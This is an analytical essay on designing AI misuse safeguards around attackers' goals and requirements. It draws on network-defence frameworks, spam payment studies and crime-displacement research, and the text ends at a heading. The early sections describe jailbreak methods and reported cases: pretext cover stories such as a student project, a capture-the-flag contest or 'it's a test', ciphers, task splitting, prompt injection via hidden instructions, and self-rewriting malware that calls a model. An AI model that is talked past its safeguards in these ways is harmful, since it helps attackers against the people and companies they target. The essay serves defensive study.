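# AI safeguards against attackers who keep their goals and change their methods

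## The argument for targeting goals, and the terms it uses

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop people from using an AI system for harm. It can be built into the model, placed around it, or included in the terms on which a company grants access. When a company blocks one method of misuse, attackers can often find another that serves the same goal. This is the argument for designing safeguards around what attackers want or need rather than the methods they currently use.

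In 2025, the Iranian state-sponsored hacking group TEMP.Zagros kept seeking help with malware from Gemini, Google's AI model, while changing its stated reasons. The group had relied on publicly available tools and now wanted to develop its own malware. When Gemini refused requests, the group claimed to be a student finishing a university project, or to be writing a paper or an "international article" on cybersecurity. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that the hackers gave themselves away when they asked for help with a script that contained the address of their control server and its encryption key. Google disrupted the wider campaign, disabled the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards.

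Another group, with links to China, had an easier time. Gemini declined to look for weaknesses in a computer system the group had already broken into. The group then posed as a player in a capture-the-flag contest, a legal game for practising hacking, and Gemini helped. The group opened many of its later requests with the same claim.

### How companies protect a deployed model

Protection starts inside the model, with refusal training. Developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals, and reward it for answers that human raters or other AI models judge acceptable, until it declines harmful requests on its own. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, notes as a weakness that this training changes the model's surface behavior but not its underlying capability. A model that refuses to write malware may therefore still be able to write it.

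A classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI model that judges whether to block a request to the main model or an answer from it. Classifiers miss some dangerous requests and block some harmless ones, which are called false positives. To miss fewer dangerous requests, a company can set the classifier to block some that are probably harmless too. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, calls this band of requests the "safety margin". In June 2026, Anthropic set a much wider margin for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and expected the blocks to frustrate users. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, an older model answers instead.

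Account monitoring works more slowly. The company reviews past use for patterns of misuse and can ban the accounts behind them. Suspicion of a user can also change how the model responds. For example, OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model to refuse a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

Developers can also limit who gets a model. Anthropic released Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. OpenAI released Astra first to a small group that included the US government and companies in a trusted-access programme for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026).

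Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each describe a combination of such layers, which engineers call defence in depth. If a request gets past one layer, the next may still stop it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) draws the layers as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. The defence works only as long as the holes do not line up, and the report cites research in which attackers designed their attacks to break each layer in turn.

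### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail. The pretended contest entry was one. Others put the request into a cipher or a language that was rare in the model's training data, or split a harmful task into pieces that each look innocent. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list these in the second full edition of the same report, and add that many leading models now resist most of them but new ones keep turning up. Some jailbreaks unlock a single narrow behaviour, while a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain. Anthropic considers universal jailbreaks the most worrying.

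The changes in method need not be clever. In August 2026 Raphael Satter of Reuters reported on 28 chat sessions between a ransomware gang called Aur0ra and the AI agent in Cursor, a coding assistant. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with some independence as well as answering questions.) The gang used the agent to help it break into at least seven companies. According to Gambit Security, the startup that found the logs, the agent refused a handful of times, and the hackers almost always got round the refusal by restarting the conversation and insisting that it was all a test.

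In a prompt injection, an attacker turns an agent against its user by hiding instructions in the web pages, emails or files the agent reads as it works. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026) covers more than two dozen security flaws that a project documented in AI coding assistants during August 2025. Hidden instructions could make some of those assistants leak private data or run an attacker's code. Bengio and colleagues instead use the term for inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards, whoever supplies them. They report that in 2025 sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten tries.

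### Goals, requirements and techniques

An attacker's goal is the outcome they want, such as stolen money or a working weapon. A technique is a method of getting past a safeguard, and the attacker may replace it with another. The university project and the contest were both techniques. A requirement is something every practical route to the goal needs, whichever technique the attacker picks.

In June 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group identified PROMPTFLUX, experimental malware built to use Gemini to rewrite its own code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. One variant was meant to do this every hour, so software that searches for known code would be looking for versions that were soon replaced. But every new version had to carry the key that gave it access to Gemini, because it needed the model to produce the next one. Access to the model was therefore a requirement that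 stayed the same while the code changed, and Google could act on it. It disabled the assets behind the malware.

It is less clear how firm a requirement it was, since the author might have switched to a different supplier. PROMPTSTEAL, which Russian military hackers used against Ukraine in the same month, sent its queries to Qwen. Qwen is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter its parameters.

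### Three kinds of safeguard

A technique-based safeguard recognises or blocks a known method of attack. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Before bringing it back, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

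A harm-based safeguard looks for the harmful content or action itself, however the attacker obtained it. Anthropic's published list of prohibited uses that Fable 5's classifiers should always block includes developing, improving, or debugging malware. If the classifier works, a cover story makes no difference, because the student and the contest player are both asking for malware.

A capability-based safeguard removes dangerous knowledge or power from the model or agent. Developers can filter the training data, for example by removing virology papers that might help someone make a biological weapon. Attackers cannot extract knowledge the model never learned by rewording their requests. However, the Frontier Model Forum warns that an attacker may be able to restore the missing knowledge through the prompt or further training, and that a model may infer some of it from harmless material.

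Real safeguards do not always fit under one heading. Anthropic's new classifier was built because of a single bypass, but it responds to the behaviour that Amazon's researchers drew out of the model, so it judges content to some extent. Account bans and access limits fall outside the scheme because they sort people and do not judge the content of requests.

### The six premises

Written out as an argument, the advice to target goals needs six premises:

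1. Attackers keep their goal when a safeguard blocks their method.
2. They can replace the method cheaply.
3. Every practical route to the goal has a requirement that is hard to replace.
4. A safeguard can detect or remove that requirement.
5. This costs legitimate users an acceptable amount.
6. The attacker cannot get the same help elsewhere.

The conclusion is that safeguards should target the requirement or the harm. Each premise can fail without the others, with different consequences. If most attackers gave up after a refusal, or if every new technique took them months to develop, blocking known techniques might be enough. If the same help is available elsewhere, even a perfect safeguard protects only the company's own product.

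The evidence on whether attackers keep their goals comes from records of what they did after an AI refused them, and from criminologists' work on displacement, the shift of blocked misconduct to another place, target or method. The AI records probably overrepresent persistent attackers, because companies write up the attackers they noticed, and someone who tries five times is easier to notice than someone who tries once. Some attackers do appear to stop. Computer Weekly, covering an earlier Google report, described a group that asked Gemini for code for a tool to knock websites offline and abandoned the session after a refusal. But the group may have continued elsewhere. Cisco Talos, a security research group, watched one actor abandon a model with restrictions and finish the task on an uncensored version, and the first model's supplier could easily have thought the actor had given up.

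An attacker who changes methods to get past a safeguard bears an evasion cost, which is the time, money and skill this takes and the risk it carries. Experiments can measure this cost, provided that the attackers know which defence they face and may adjust to it. The history of jailbreaks and their fixes also provides evidence. Early indications conflict. The evasion cost for Aur0ra's hackers seems to have been close to zero, but Anthropic says its classifiers make the cost of jailbreaking Fable 5 very high, and at the end of June 2026 it knew of no universal jailbreak for the model.

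Evidence about what a crime requires has to come from people who know how that particular crime works and which of its steps an offender can skip or buy from someone else. Evidence about ransomware will be of little use for nerve agents.

Technical tests of detection measure how often a classifier catches harmful content in an unfamiliar form, and tests of removal check whether attackers can restore knowledge that a developer took out. Detection is harder when help is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking operator's direct requests for malicious code, and the operator then asked for building blocks that were not malicious in themselves. Google Threat Intelligence Group likewise acknowledges that the questions from the attacker who posed as a contestant would have been benign if a real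 contestant had asked them.

Researchers can measure the burden on legitimate users by counting false positives and collecting accounts of the problems that blocks cause. In Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos said models are in a "tough spot" because some people search for vulnerabilities for a living. Cisco Talos recounts that during a July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the firm's main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data, which delayed the response. Whether the measured burden is acceptable is partly a value judgement, and it depends on how bad the prevented harm would have been.

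The last premise depends on capability gain, which is what an attacker can do with the AI system beyond what other available tools allow. Testers can estimate it by giving the same task to other models and tools. Anthropic did so after the Amazon report and found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. OpenAI found no evidence that the Russian-speaking operator had gained anything unavailable from public resources.

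Such findings go out of date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same output today has a capability gain of zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. Attackers may also use different AI models at different points in one operation, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns. In that case, a refusal from one company may not delay them for long.

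## What stays fixed: goals, requirements and techniques

A company cannot block a goal, because the goal is in the attacker's mind. It can act only on what it sees, such as requests, files, payments and network traffic. In practice, targeting goals means targeting something the attacker needs to achieve them. The advice therefore depends on the third premise, that every practical route has a requirement that is hard to replace. Network defenders have been ranking candidates for such requirements for more than a decade. Researchers who studied email spam found one, and then happened to observe other people attacking it.

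### The Pyramid of Pain

In February 2013 the security company Mandiant published a report on a hacking group known as Comment Crew, with appendices of clues that other organisations could use to detect the group. David Bianco (2013), in *The Pyramid of Pain*, complained that almost nobody was using these clues well. Defenders focused on the group's domain names and paid little attention to the appendix on how more than 40 of its tools behaved. Bianco's pyramid ranks each clue by how much trouble it causes attackers to lose the use of what the clue identifies, such as a domain name or a tool.

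Hash values are at the bottom. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's entire contents. Two different files almost never share a hash, so a match is close to proof that the defender has found known malware. But changing a single bit of the file produces an unrelated hash, so malware that rewrites itself, like PROMPTFLUX, would defeat this kind of check.

IP addresses, the numerical addresses of machines on the internet, come next. Nearly every attack needs a network connection and therefore an address, but not a particular one. Bianco notes that attackers who use an anonymising service such as Tor may change addresses often without noticing. Domain names are slightly harder to replace because someone has to register, pay for and host each one, and a new name can take a day or two to become visible across the internet.

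The middle of the pyramid holds the traces that an attack leaves in network traffic or on a machine. For example, a scanning tool may identify itself to websites with a label that is wrong by one space or semicolon. If the defender blocks that label, the attacker has to work out what gave the tool away and fix it, which takes time even if the repair is trivial. The tools themselves are above these traces. A defender who can recognise a tool in many ways forces the attacker to find or write another one and learn to use it.

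The top level is tactics, techniques and procedures, meaning how attackers work. One example is Pass-the-Hash, in which an intruder copies stored login credentials and reuses them. Many tools can do this, so a defender who detects the technique itself doesn't need to know which tool the intruder used. Bianco thinks attackers who keep having their techniques blocked must either give up or develop new methods from scratch.

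Even the behaviours at the top of Bianco's pyramid are techniques, which an attacker can replace while keeping the same goal. An intruder who can no longer reuse stored credentials, for example, might trick an employee into revealing a password. Bianco's point, though, is that these techniques are very hard to replace.

*What Do You Get When You Cross a Pyramid With A Chain?*, which Bianco posted six days later, compares the resources each side spends. A defender who tracks addresses may have to follow hundreds of them, each in use only briefly, while the attacker can get thousands of throwaway addresses by renting a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. At the top of the pyramid, the defender spends a lot once to learn to detect behaviour and little on each later detection, but the attacker has to spend heavily on every new way of working. Bianco offers no measurements, so the ranking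 is a practitioner's judgement, though few people would dispute the order.

### Scoring how hard a detection is to evade

In 2023 the Center for Threat-Informed Defense turned the pyramid into Summiting the Pyramid, a system for scoring detection rules, which are the searches that security teams run over their computers' logs. The centre belongs to MITRE, the American non-profit behind ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. The five levels below follow *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* (2025).

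| Level | What the rule relies on | What the attacker must do to evade it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short-lived values such as file names, hashes and addresses | Change the value |
| 2 | Features of a tool the attacker brings | Alter or replace the tool |
| 3 | Features of a tool already on the target's system | Alter or avoid a tool the defender manages |
| 4 | Behaviour common to some ways of carrying out a technique | Carry it out in a substantially different way |
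| 5 | Behaviour common to every way of carrying it out | Use another technique |

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense scores a rule for detecting AdFind, a program that intruders use to explore a company's network. The rule raises an alarm when a file named adfind.exe runs with certain commands. To change the commands, an attacker has to edit the program's source code, so a rule that checked only the commands would score Level 2. But this rule also requires the file name, which anyone can change. Because both conditions must hold, the rule is only as robust as the weaker one and scores Level 1. Checking the original name recorded inside the program, instead of the name on the disk, raises the rule to Level 2, because an attacker then has to rebuild the program or edit its raw contents.

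Level 5 comes closest to a requirement. The centre says rules at this level detect "choke points or invariant behaviors", which no version of the technique can avoid. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) explains how to build such a rule. The defender first looks for a "spanning set", a set of signs that appears however an attacker carries out the technique, and chooses one that is hard to evade and, as far as possible, specific to malicious use. The defender then adds exceptions so that the rule doesn't flag innocent activity. These exceptions have to rest on details that are hard to fake, because an attacker who can fake them can avoid detection.

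Most rules in use probably fall well short of this. Sundar (2026) says in *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function* that many can still be evaded with little effort. Security teams may not realise this, because they often chart their defences as a grid of techniques and colour a technique's square green if they have any rule for it. Feffer (2026) proposes in *Beyond the Heatmap* that teams count the different ways of carrying out each technique. For instance, intruders can make Windows run a program at a set time through PowerShell or by editing the system registry directly. If a technique has eight known versions and a team's rules catch two, the team's coverage of that technique is 2/8.

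Even a score of 8/8 would cover only one technique. If a rule caught every way of scheduling a program, an intruder could still start the program by other means.

Moving up the levels can also bring more false alarms. As Feffer points out, a sign that attackers cannot avoid may be one that ordinary users produce all day, while a very specific sign gives few false alarms but is easy to change. For some techniques, which Cunningham and Feffer (2026) call ambiguous in *Context to Confidence*, the usual data cannot show whether the person meant harm. They first rated sources of log data for one ambiguous technique at a time, but decided that this did not reflect how attackers operate and regrouped the techniques by the objective they serve, such as abusing credentials. Network defenders had thus arrived, for practical reasons, at something like the advice to target goals.

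### Schneier's case against guessing the plot

Bruce Schneier (2009) had made a blunter version of the argument about counterterrorism some years earlier, in *Beyond Security Theater*. He attacked the practice of building defences around the last plot. Airports, for example, screened shoes and confiscated liquids because terrorists had tried to use them. Schneier calls an overly specific attack scenario a "movie-plot threat", and argues that a defence against one works only if the defenders happen to guess the next plot. They are unlikely to, because the United States alone has five million commercial buildings and terrorists have hundreds of possible tactics. If guards check shoes and the attackers hide their explosives in other clothing, the money spent on checking shoes is wasted.

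Schneier would spend it on stages that different plots share. Whatever the method, attackers have to plan, recruit people, find money and practise, and emergency services have to respond afterwards. British police caught the "liquid bombers" in London through ordinary intelligence and investigation. Schneier says they would have made the arrests whatever target and explosive the group had chosen.

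This argument seems right about the shared stages, but it dismisses the defence of particular targets too quickly. Schneier grants that aeroplanes attract terrorists because a small bomb can kill everyone aboard. If so, diverting a bomber to a target where the same bomb would kill fewer people has some value, even though the bomber has not given up. How often this works is a question for research on displacement.

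Schneier also thinks terrorism is rare mainly because it is difficult. Willing recruits are scarce, plans are hard to coordinate, and people make mistakes. That fits the third premise rather well, because on his account terrorists have plenty of methods but too few people willing and able to use them.

### A model of switching methods

Schneier's complaint assumes that an attacker's next method works about as well as the one the defence blocked. A small model shows how much this assumption matters.

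Suppose 100 people would like to do the same harmful thing, and its value to them is spread evenly between 0 and 100. Three methods would work. Their difficulties, which combine money, time and risk, are 10, 12 and 15 on the same scale. Everyone picks the easiest method available, and attacks only if the goal is worth more to them than the method's difficulty. The number of attackers is then 100 minus the difficulty of the easiest available method.

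| Defence | Costs of the methods | Cheapest | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 12, 15 | 10 | 90 |
| Block the cheapest method | 12, 15 | 12 | 88 |
| Block the two cheapest methods | 15 | 15 | 85 |
| Add 60 to two methods but miss the third | 70, 72, 15 | 15 | 85 |
| Add 60 to every method | 70, 72, 75 | 70 | 30 |

Blocking the easiest method stops two out of 90 people. The other 88 switch methods, so an observer would conclude that attackers keep their goals. But making every method 60 points harder leads 60 of the same 90 people to give up, even though what they want hasn't changed. A "fixed goal" is therefore a matter of degree. People keep a goal until pursuing it becomes too hard, and the 88 looked stubborn mostly because the next method was only two points harder.

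The fourth row shows why the premise has to cover every practical route. If a defence makes two methods very hard to use but overlooks the third, all the attackers switch to the third, just as they would if the first two were blocked outright.

In the model, blocking a technique is good policy when the next-cheapest one costs much more. If the second-cheapest technique cost 50 instead of 12, blocking the cheapest would cut the number of attackers from 90 to 50.

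The even spread of values is the least realistic assumption. If a hostile government runs all 100 attackers and each values the goal at more than 75, none of the defences in the table deters anyone. If the attackers are amateurs who value it at less than 20, adding 60 to every route stops them all. The model also treats costs as known and fixed, whereas real attackers discover them as they go and can lower them for each other by sharing what works. Raising costs also leaves the most determined attackers. The 30 who remain after the last defence value the goal at 85 on average, compared with 55 for the original 90. If determined attackers do more damage, harm falls proportionally less than the number of attackers.

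### Finding the bottleneck in spam

Few studies have examined which parts of a criminal business are hard to replace. The most thorough covered spam that sold pills, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. By 2010 spammers rarely ran the shops they advertised. They worked on commission, typically 30–50% of each sale, for affiliate programmes, which supplied the websites and arranged payment and delivery.

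Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, traced the operation behind one such email. On 27 October 2010 a botnet called Grum sent an advertisement for Viagra. The link led to a domain registered with a Russian company nine days earlier. A server in China helped direct the browser to the site, a machine in Brazil delivered the page, and the payment page came from Turkey. The money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and ten days later tablets arrived in the post from India.

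The researchers wanted to know which of these links had the fewest substitutes. Over three months they gathered nearly a billion web addresses from spam and sent automated browsers to the domains behind 98% of them. They sorted the shops in their three product categories into 45 affiliate programmes, then attempted 120 purchases. Of these, 76 were authorised and 56 were completed, and all but seven of the completed purchases produced a delivery. The company that issued their payment cards gave them the transaction records, which identified the seller's bank.

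Three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study by Levchenko and colleagues. Domain registration was concentrated too, with one Russian company, NauNet, registering almost 40% of the advertised domains. But domains and hosting were easier to replace than banks. A spammer who lost a domain could buy another for under a dollar, and hosting that ignored complaints started at about $30 a month. A shop needs a merchant account to take card payments, and opening one normally meant days or weeks of checks. The quickest middlemen the researchers could find wanted at least five days and held back part of the seller's takings in case of trouble.

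In the model's terms, domains and hosting had substitutes at 12, but bank accounts did not. The researchers kept making test purchases for four months after the main study and found only one new bank. Three large pharmacy programmes had moved to it, while other sellers kept the same bank or moved among those already on the list. Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American card-issuing banks refuse certain payments to the banks that served spammers. They thought a blacklist based on test purchases could grow faster than sellers could open new accounts.

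This was still a prediction, because the study measured how few banks the sellers used when hardly anyone was trying to stop them, and they might have found others if more people had tried. The 95% figure also assumes that all shops in a programme used the same bank, which the purchases supported with two exceptions.

### What happened when the accounts closed

Soon afterwards, in 2011, Visa tightened its rules on online pharmacies and counterfeit goods, and owners of well-known brands began making test purchases and filing complaints in earnest. Under their contracts with Visa and MasterCard, banks must not let merchants sell goods that are illegal in the buyer's country. According to Krebs on Security (2012), a news site on cybercrime, the card association responds to a complaint by warning the merchant's bank, which investigates and may contest the claim. A bank that neither contests the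 claim nor acts on it faces escalating fines.

In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) used this as a natural experiment. Over two years, they tried to place 676 orders with 25 pharmacy programmes and 15 software programmes. The 429 orders that succeeded went through 30 banks. They also obtained data on about 170 complaints, including the date of each complaint and the account it named. In all but a few cases, the account disappeared within 30 days.

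Sellers usually stayed in business after losing an account. McCoy and colleagues looked at the next purchase after an account fell out of use. It went through a different bank 69% of the time if the account had drawn a complaint, compared with 45% if it had not. The share of accounts after which no purchase succeeded was about the same, at 21% with a complaint and 18% without.

The results differed between the two trades, which the average does not show. Among software sellers, 6 of the 16 accounts that had drawn complaints were followed by no successful purchase, compared with 8 of the 44 that had not. For pharmacies the figures were 4 of 32 and 26 of 141, so there was no sign that complaints stopped them. The numbers are small, and the brand owners did not choose their targets at random.

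Other evidence supports the finding about software. In late November 2011 the OEMPay programme told its affiliates that it was closing while it looked for a new bank. A participant on a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era" (OEM is the trade's name for pirated software), and a week later that every such programme had closed. In fact, some survived. The timing was also unlucky for software sellers, because one of the four banks they had relied on was in the middle of a Baltic banking crisis.

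McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to persistence. A single large software maker had complained about every programme it could find and pursued each one to its next account, so any bank that took on such a client could expect more complaints. Complaints against pharmacies were less consistent. The pharmacies also ran a bigger and more profitable business, so they had more reason to pay for a workaround. The study cannot separate the two explanations.

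Even a successful move was expensive. Banks commonly withheld 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months, and a seller whose account closed was likely to lose that money, which in many cases was more than $1 million. One pharmacy affiliate complained that Visa was doing them severe damage.

Some sellers found it easier to hide from investigators than to move. A complaint required a test purchase, so these sellers tried to stop investigators from completing one. They telephoned new customers to confirm orders or asked for a scan of a driving licence. These checks also drove away real buyers, and an affiliate of one programme reported that only about 10% of orders now went through. McCoy (2016) later described payment processors that shared blacklists of suspicious buyers.

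Sellers also disguised their transactions. In 2010 nearly 90% of the pharmacy payments in the data of McCoy and colleagues carried the correct code for medicines. By the last two months of the study, close to 70% were labelled as something else, such as groceries or cosmetics. Two software programmes stopped selling the complaining company's products but still sold other companies' products, and they kept their banks. All these sellers still needed card payments, but they had made that need harder to detect or act on, so a defender who correctly identified the requirement could still fail to stop them.

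### Requirements with substitutes, and goals without requirements

Attackers may be able to replace something they require, and the spam studies show that the difficulty depends on what it is. The sellers could replace a merchant account, and usually a bank. They had much more trouble replacing the card networks, because their customers were ordinary people who expected to pay by card. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier research finding that a large online pharmacy received more than 95% of its revenue through those networks. Some sellers who lost card payments turned to Western Union or electronic cheques. Software sellers tried PayPal and Bitcoin, reportedly without success.

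The sellers needed cards because their customers would not put up with less convenient ways to pay. A ransomware gang has the same goal, money, but does not share that requirement. Its victims will learn to use cryptocurrency if that is how they get their files back, so closing merchant accounts does not affect the gang.

Markets can make requirements weaker too. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues, 2015) describes internet crime as assembled from dozens of components that criminals buy from specialists. This gives defenders an opportunity, since many crimes may depend on the same few suppliers. But criminals who lose a supplier, or who never had the skill to work without one, know where to look for one.

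A narrow goal generally leaves an attacker fewer choices than a broad one, and some goals may have no requirement that defenders can use. Someone selling imitation Viagra to Americans has to accept payment methods that Americans use. Someone making a weapon from a particular virus may need DNA that suppliers can refuse to make. Someone who only wants to frighten a city can choose among Schneier's hundreds of tactics, which have little in common beyond people, money and planning. Someone spreading a false story about a politician needs little more than fluent writing and a place to post it, which millions of honest people also need.

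## What crime prevention found about displacement

Long before anyone misused a chatbot, criminologists were arguing about whether attackers keep their goal when a safeguard such as a lock, street lighting or a police patrol blocks their method. Sceptics thought a burglar who couldn't get into one house would burgle another, so prevention only moved crime around. Criminologists call this the hydraulic view because it treats crime like a liquid that has to come out somewhere.

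Decades of evaluations suggest that sceptics were mostly wrong to expect prevention merely to displace ordinary crime. But the evaluations mainly tracked moves from one place to another, while the advice on AI safeguards depends more on changes of method, which researchers have studied much less. Some terrorists and online criminals also seem to switch methods more readily than burglars do.

### Six kinds of displacement

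Offenders can change the place, time, target or method of a crime, or turn to a different offence. Someone else may take over from them instead. The AI examples below are hypothetical except the fake university project, which Google reported.

| What changes | Example from crime | Example from AI misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A drug dealer moves a few streets away from a patrol | A user takes a refused request to another company's model |
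| Time | A burglar waits until extra patrols end | A user tries again after the company relaxes a filter |
| Target | Householders mark their property, so burglars turn to shops | A scammer who can't clone a politician's voice clones a pensioner's |
| Method | A burglar who finds the back alley gated goes in at the front | A hacker asks for malware as a university project |
| Offence | A burglar takes up car theft | A user who can't get malware asks for scam emails |
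| Offender | A rival serves an arrested dealer's customers | A banned user's customers hire someone else |

A change of method fits the premise best because the offender still wants the same thing. In other kinds of displacement, whether the goal stays the same depends on how broadly one describes it. A burglar who switches to car theft has given up burglary but is still stealing. An arrested dealer may give up crime altogether, while the customers buy their drugs from someone else.

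Displacement can also be an improvement. Barr and Pease (1990) called it benign when the new crimes do less harm than the old ones, and malign when they do more. If burglars turn to shoplifting, the public is probably better off.

### Why offenders switch or stop

Cornish and Clarke (1987) explained displacement with rational choice theory. On this account, offenders weigh the effort, risk and reward of a particular crime, often hastily and with poor information. When something blocks that crime, they have to weigh the alternatives in the same way, and these may be riskier, less rewarding or require skills they don't have. Rational choice theorists expect offenders to switch when they are highly motivated, know other ways to offend and have suitable opportunities within reach.

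The criminologist Nick Tilley uses a thought experiment to argue that existing security stops some crimes outright and doesn't just move them. Almost anyone would expect crime to rise if everyone removed their locks, alarms and guards. The experiment can't show how many crimes security stops, though.

Bennett and Wright (1984) asked burglars what they did when something prevented a burglary. Only 43% said they would look for another opportunity. Some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day, but they may have tried again later.

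After a police crackdown in a London park, street prostitutes told Matthews (1990) that they had stopped selling sex because the obvious alternative location was too far away. People who sold drugs or sex told Weisburd and colleagues (2006) that other offenders controlled the places they might have moved to. Distance in the first case and territory in the second thus explain much of why these offenders did not move elsewhere.

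Prevention can also reduce crime beyond the places and targets it covers. Clarke and Weisburd (1994) called this a diffusion of benefits and suggested two explanations. Offenders may overestimate how far a measure reaches, as when thieves know that police are patrolling an estate but not which streets. Or they may know exactly which targets the measure leaves out but decide that the reward isn't worth the effort. One burglary prevention scheme in Liverpool also benefited nearby unprotected homes.

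### Counting the crimes that moved

Researchers usually look for displacement by comparing three areas before and after a measure begins: the treatment area, where the measure applies; a surrounding catchment area, into which offenders might move; and a control area elsewhere, which indicates what would have happened without the measure. The burglary figures in this example are invented.

| Area | Before | After | Expected without the measure | Difference |
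|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 200 | 120 | 180 | 60 fewer |
| Catchment | 100 | 100 | 90 | 10 more |
| Control | 1,000 | 900 | 900 | none |

Burglary fell by 10% in the control area, so the other two areas would probably have seen the same fall without the measure. On that assumption, the measure prevented 60 burglaries in the treatment area. The catchment area still had 100 burglaries, when a 10% fall would have left 90. Ten burglaries seem to have moved there, which leaves a net reduction of 50 burglaries.

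Bowers and Johnson (2003) devised a measure of this, the weighted displacement quotient, which divides the change in the catchment area by the change in the treatment area, after adjusting both for the control area. Here it is 10 divided by −60, or about −0.17. When an intervention has reduced crime in the treatment area, a positive quotient indicates diffusion, and one below −1 means that displacement outweighed the gain. The quotient doesn't show who committed the extra burglaries, and people who had never been in the treatment area might have committed them.

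In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding instead of trying to reform offenders. Evaluators found displacement in 26% of the cases where they looked for it, and diffusion of benefits in 27%. Only 13 evaluations had the data needed to calculate net effects. In these, any displacement was partial, so the measures prevented more crime than they displaced.

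*Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 44 studies of police work in particular places. A meta-analysis pooling the 16 studies with enough data found that crime fell significantly in the target areas and did not rise significantly nearby. Crime was most likely to fall in nearby areas too when police used problem-oriented policing, in which officers work out what causes a local problem before deciding how to respond. Narrow crackdowns were more likely to displace crime. These findings give some support to looking past an offender's current method, although the studies were about policing places, not protecting software.

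These studies would have missed offenders who moved beyond the catchment areas. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (Telep, Weisburd and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 43 studies of larger areas to check for this. A meta-analysis of 20 of those studies found that crime fell where the measures applied, with no significant displacement or diffusion of benefits overall.

A newer review, *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019), covers 65 studies of hot spots policing, which concentrates officers on small areas with a lot of crime. It pooled 40 tests for displacement and diffusion and found a small but significant diffusion of benefits. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, notes that only one study reported significant displacement.

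CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, found displacement more often than Guerette and Bowers did. It reviewed studies published up to March 2021 and found signs of displacement in 38 of the 69 that had looked for it, or 55%. Different ways of counting probably explain much of the gap. CREST counted a study if it found any displacement at all, whereas Guerette and Bowers counted individual tests. A study that looked for displacement in four ways and found it in one would count as one positive study for CREST, but as one positive result out of four for Guerette and Bowers.

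CREST also found diffusion in 30 of the 33 studies that tried to measure it, and concludes that diffusion is the more likely outcome. That figure may be too high, since researchers have more reason to measure diffusion when they suspect it. CREST also warns that many of the studies had designs too weak to show that the intervention caused the changes nearby.

Braga and colleagues cite a more basic difficulty from Barr and Pease. If displacement were complete, some of the displaced crime would fall outside the areas and offences under study, or be indistinguishable from ordinary variation. Barr and Pease concluded that "no research study, however massive, is likely to resolve the issue". The reviews therefore can't rule out that crime moved to places or offences that weren't studied, though they do make it hard to believe that most of it simply moves nearby.

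### Changes of method are harder to see

Researchers have mostly studied whether crime moves to another place. In the review by Guerette and Bowers, only 5% of the tests were for a change of time and 14% for a change of target. Displacement was found in 36% of the tests for time and 33% of those for target, compared with 23% for place. Perhaps evaluators tested for these changes mainly when they had reason to expect them. Another 49 tests were for a change of method, but Guerette and Bowers judged that the evaluations were generally too poorly designed to show how often it happened.

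Researchers can detect a change of place relatively easily, because police records normally give an address and the surrounding area can be marked on a map. To detect a change of method, they have to find out how each crime was committed before and after the preventive measure. They also have to decide which methods count as alternatives to, for example, forcing a back window, and they can't use distance on a map to do so.

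Bowers, Johnson and Hirschfield (2004) studied a scheme that put gates across the alleys behind houses. After a delay, burglars began to enter more often by the front or other routes, a change that an evaluation of only the first few weeks would have missed. Some burglars had kept their goal and changed their method, but the gates were still worth having because burglary in the area fell substantially. An evaluation that counted only front-door burglaries would have judged the scheme a failure.

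CREST's other examples include pirates who changed tactics after guarding at sea improved. Another is the port of Rotterdam, where new security measures made it harder for outsiders to smuggle cocaine. People who worked for port companies or government agencies then began helping the traffickers past security checks, or supplying them with information and access cards. CREST classifies this as a change of offender, because new people were involved. For the traffickers it was also a change of method, since they could now use someone who was allowed through the gate. Unlike most burglars, they had a valuable cargo and enough organisation to recruit insiders.

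### Terrorists after the metal detectors

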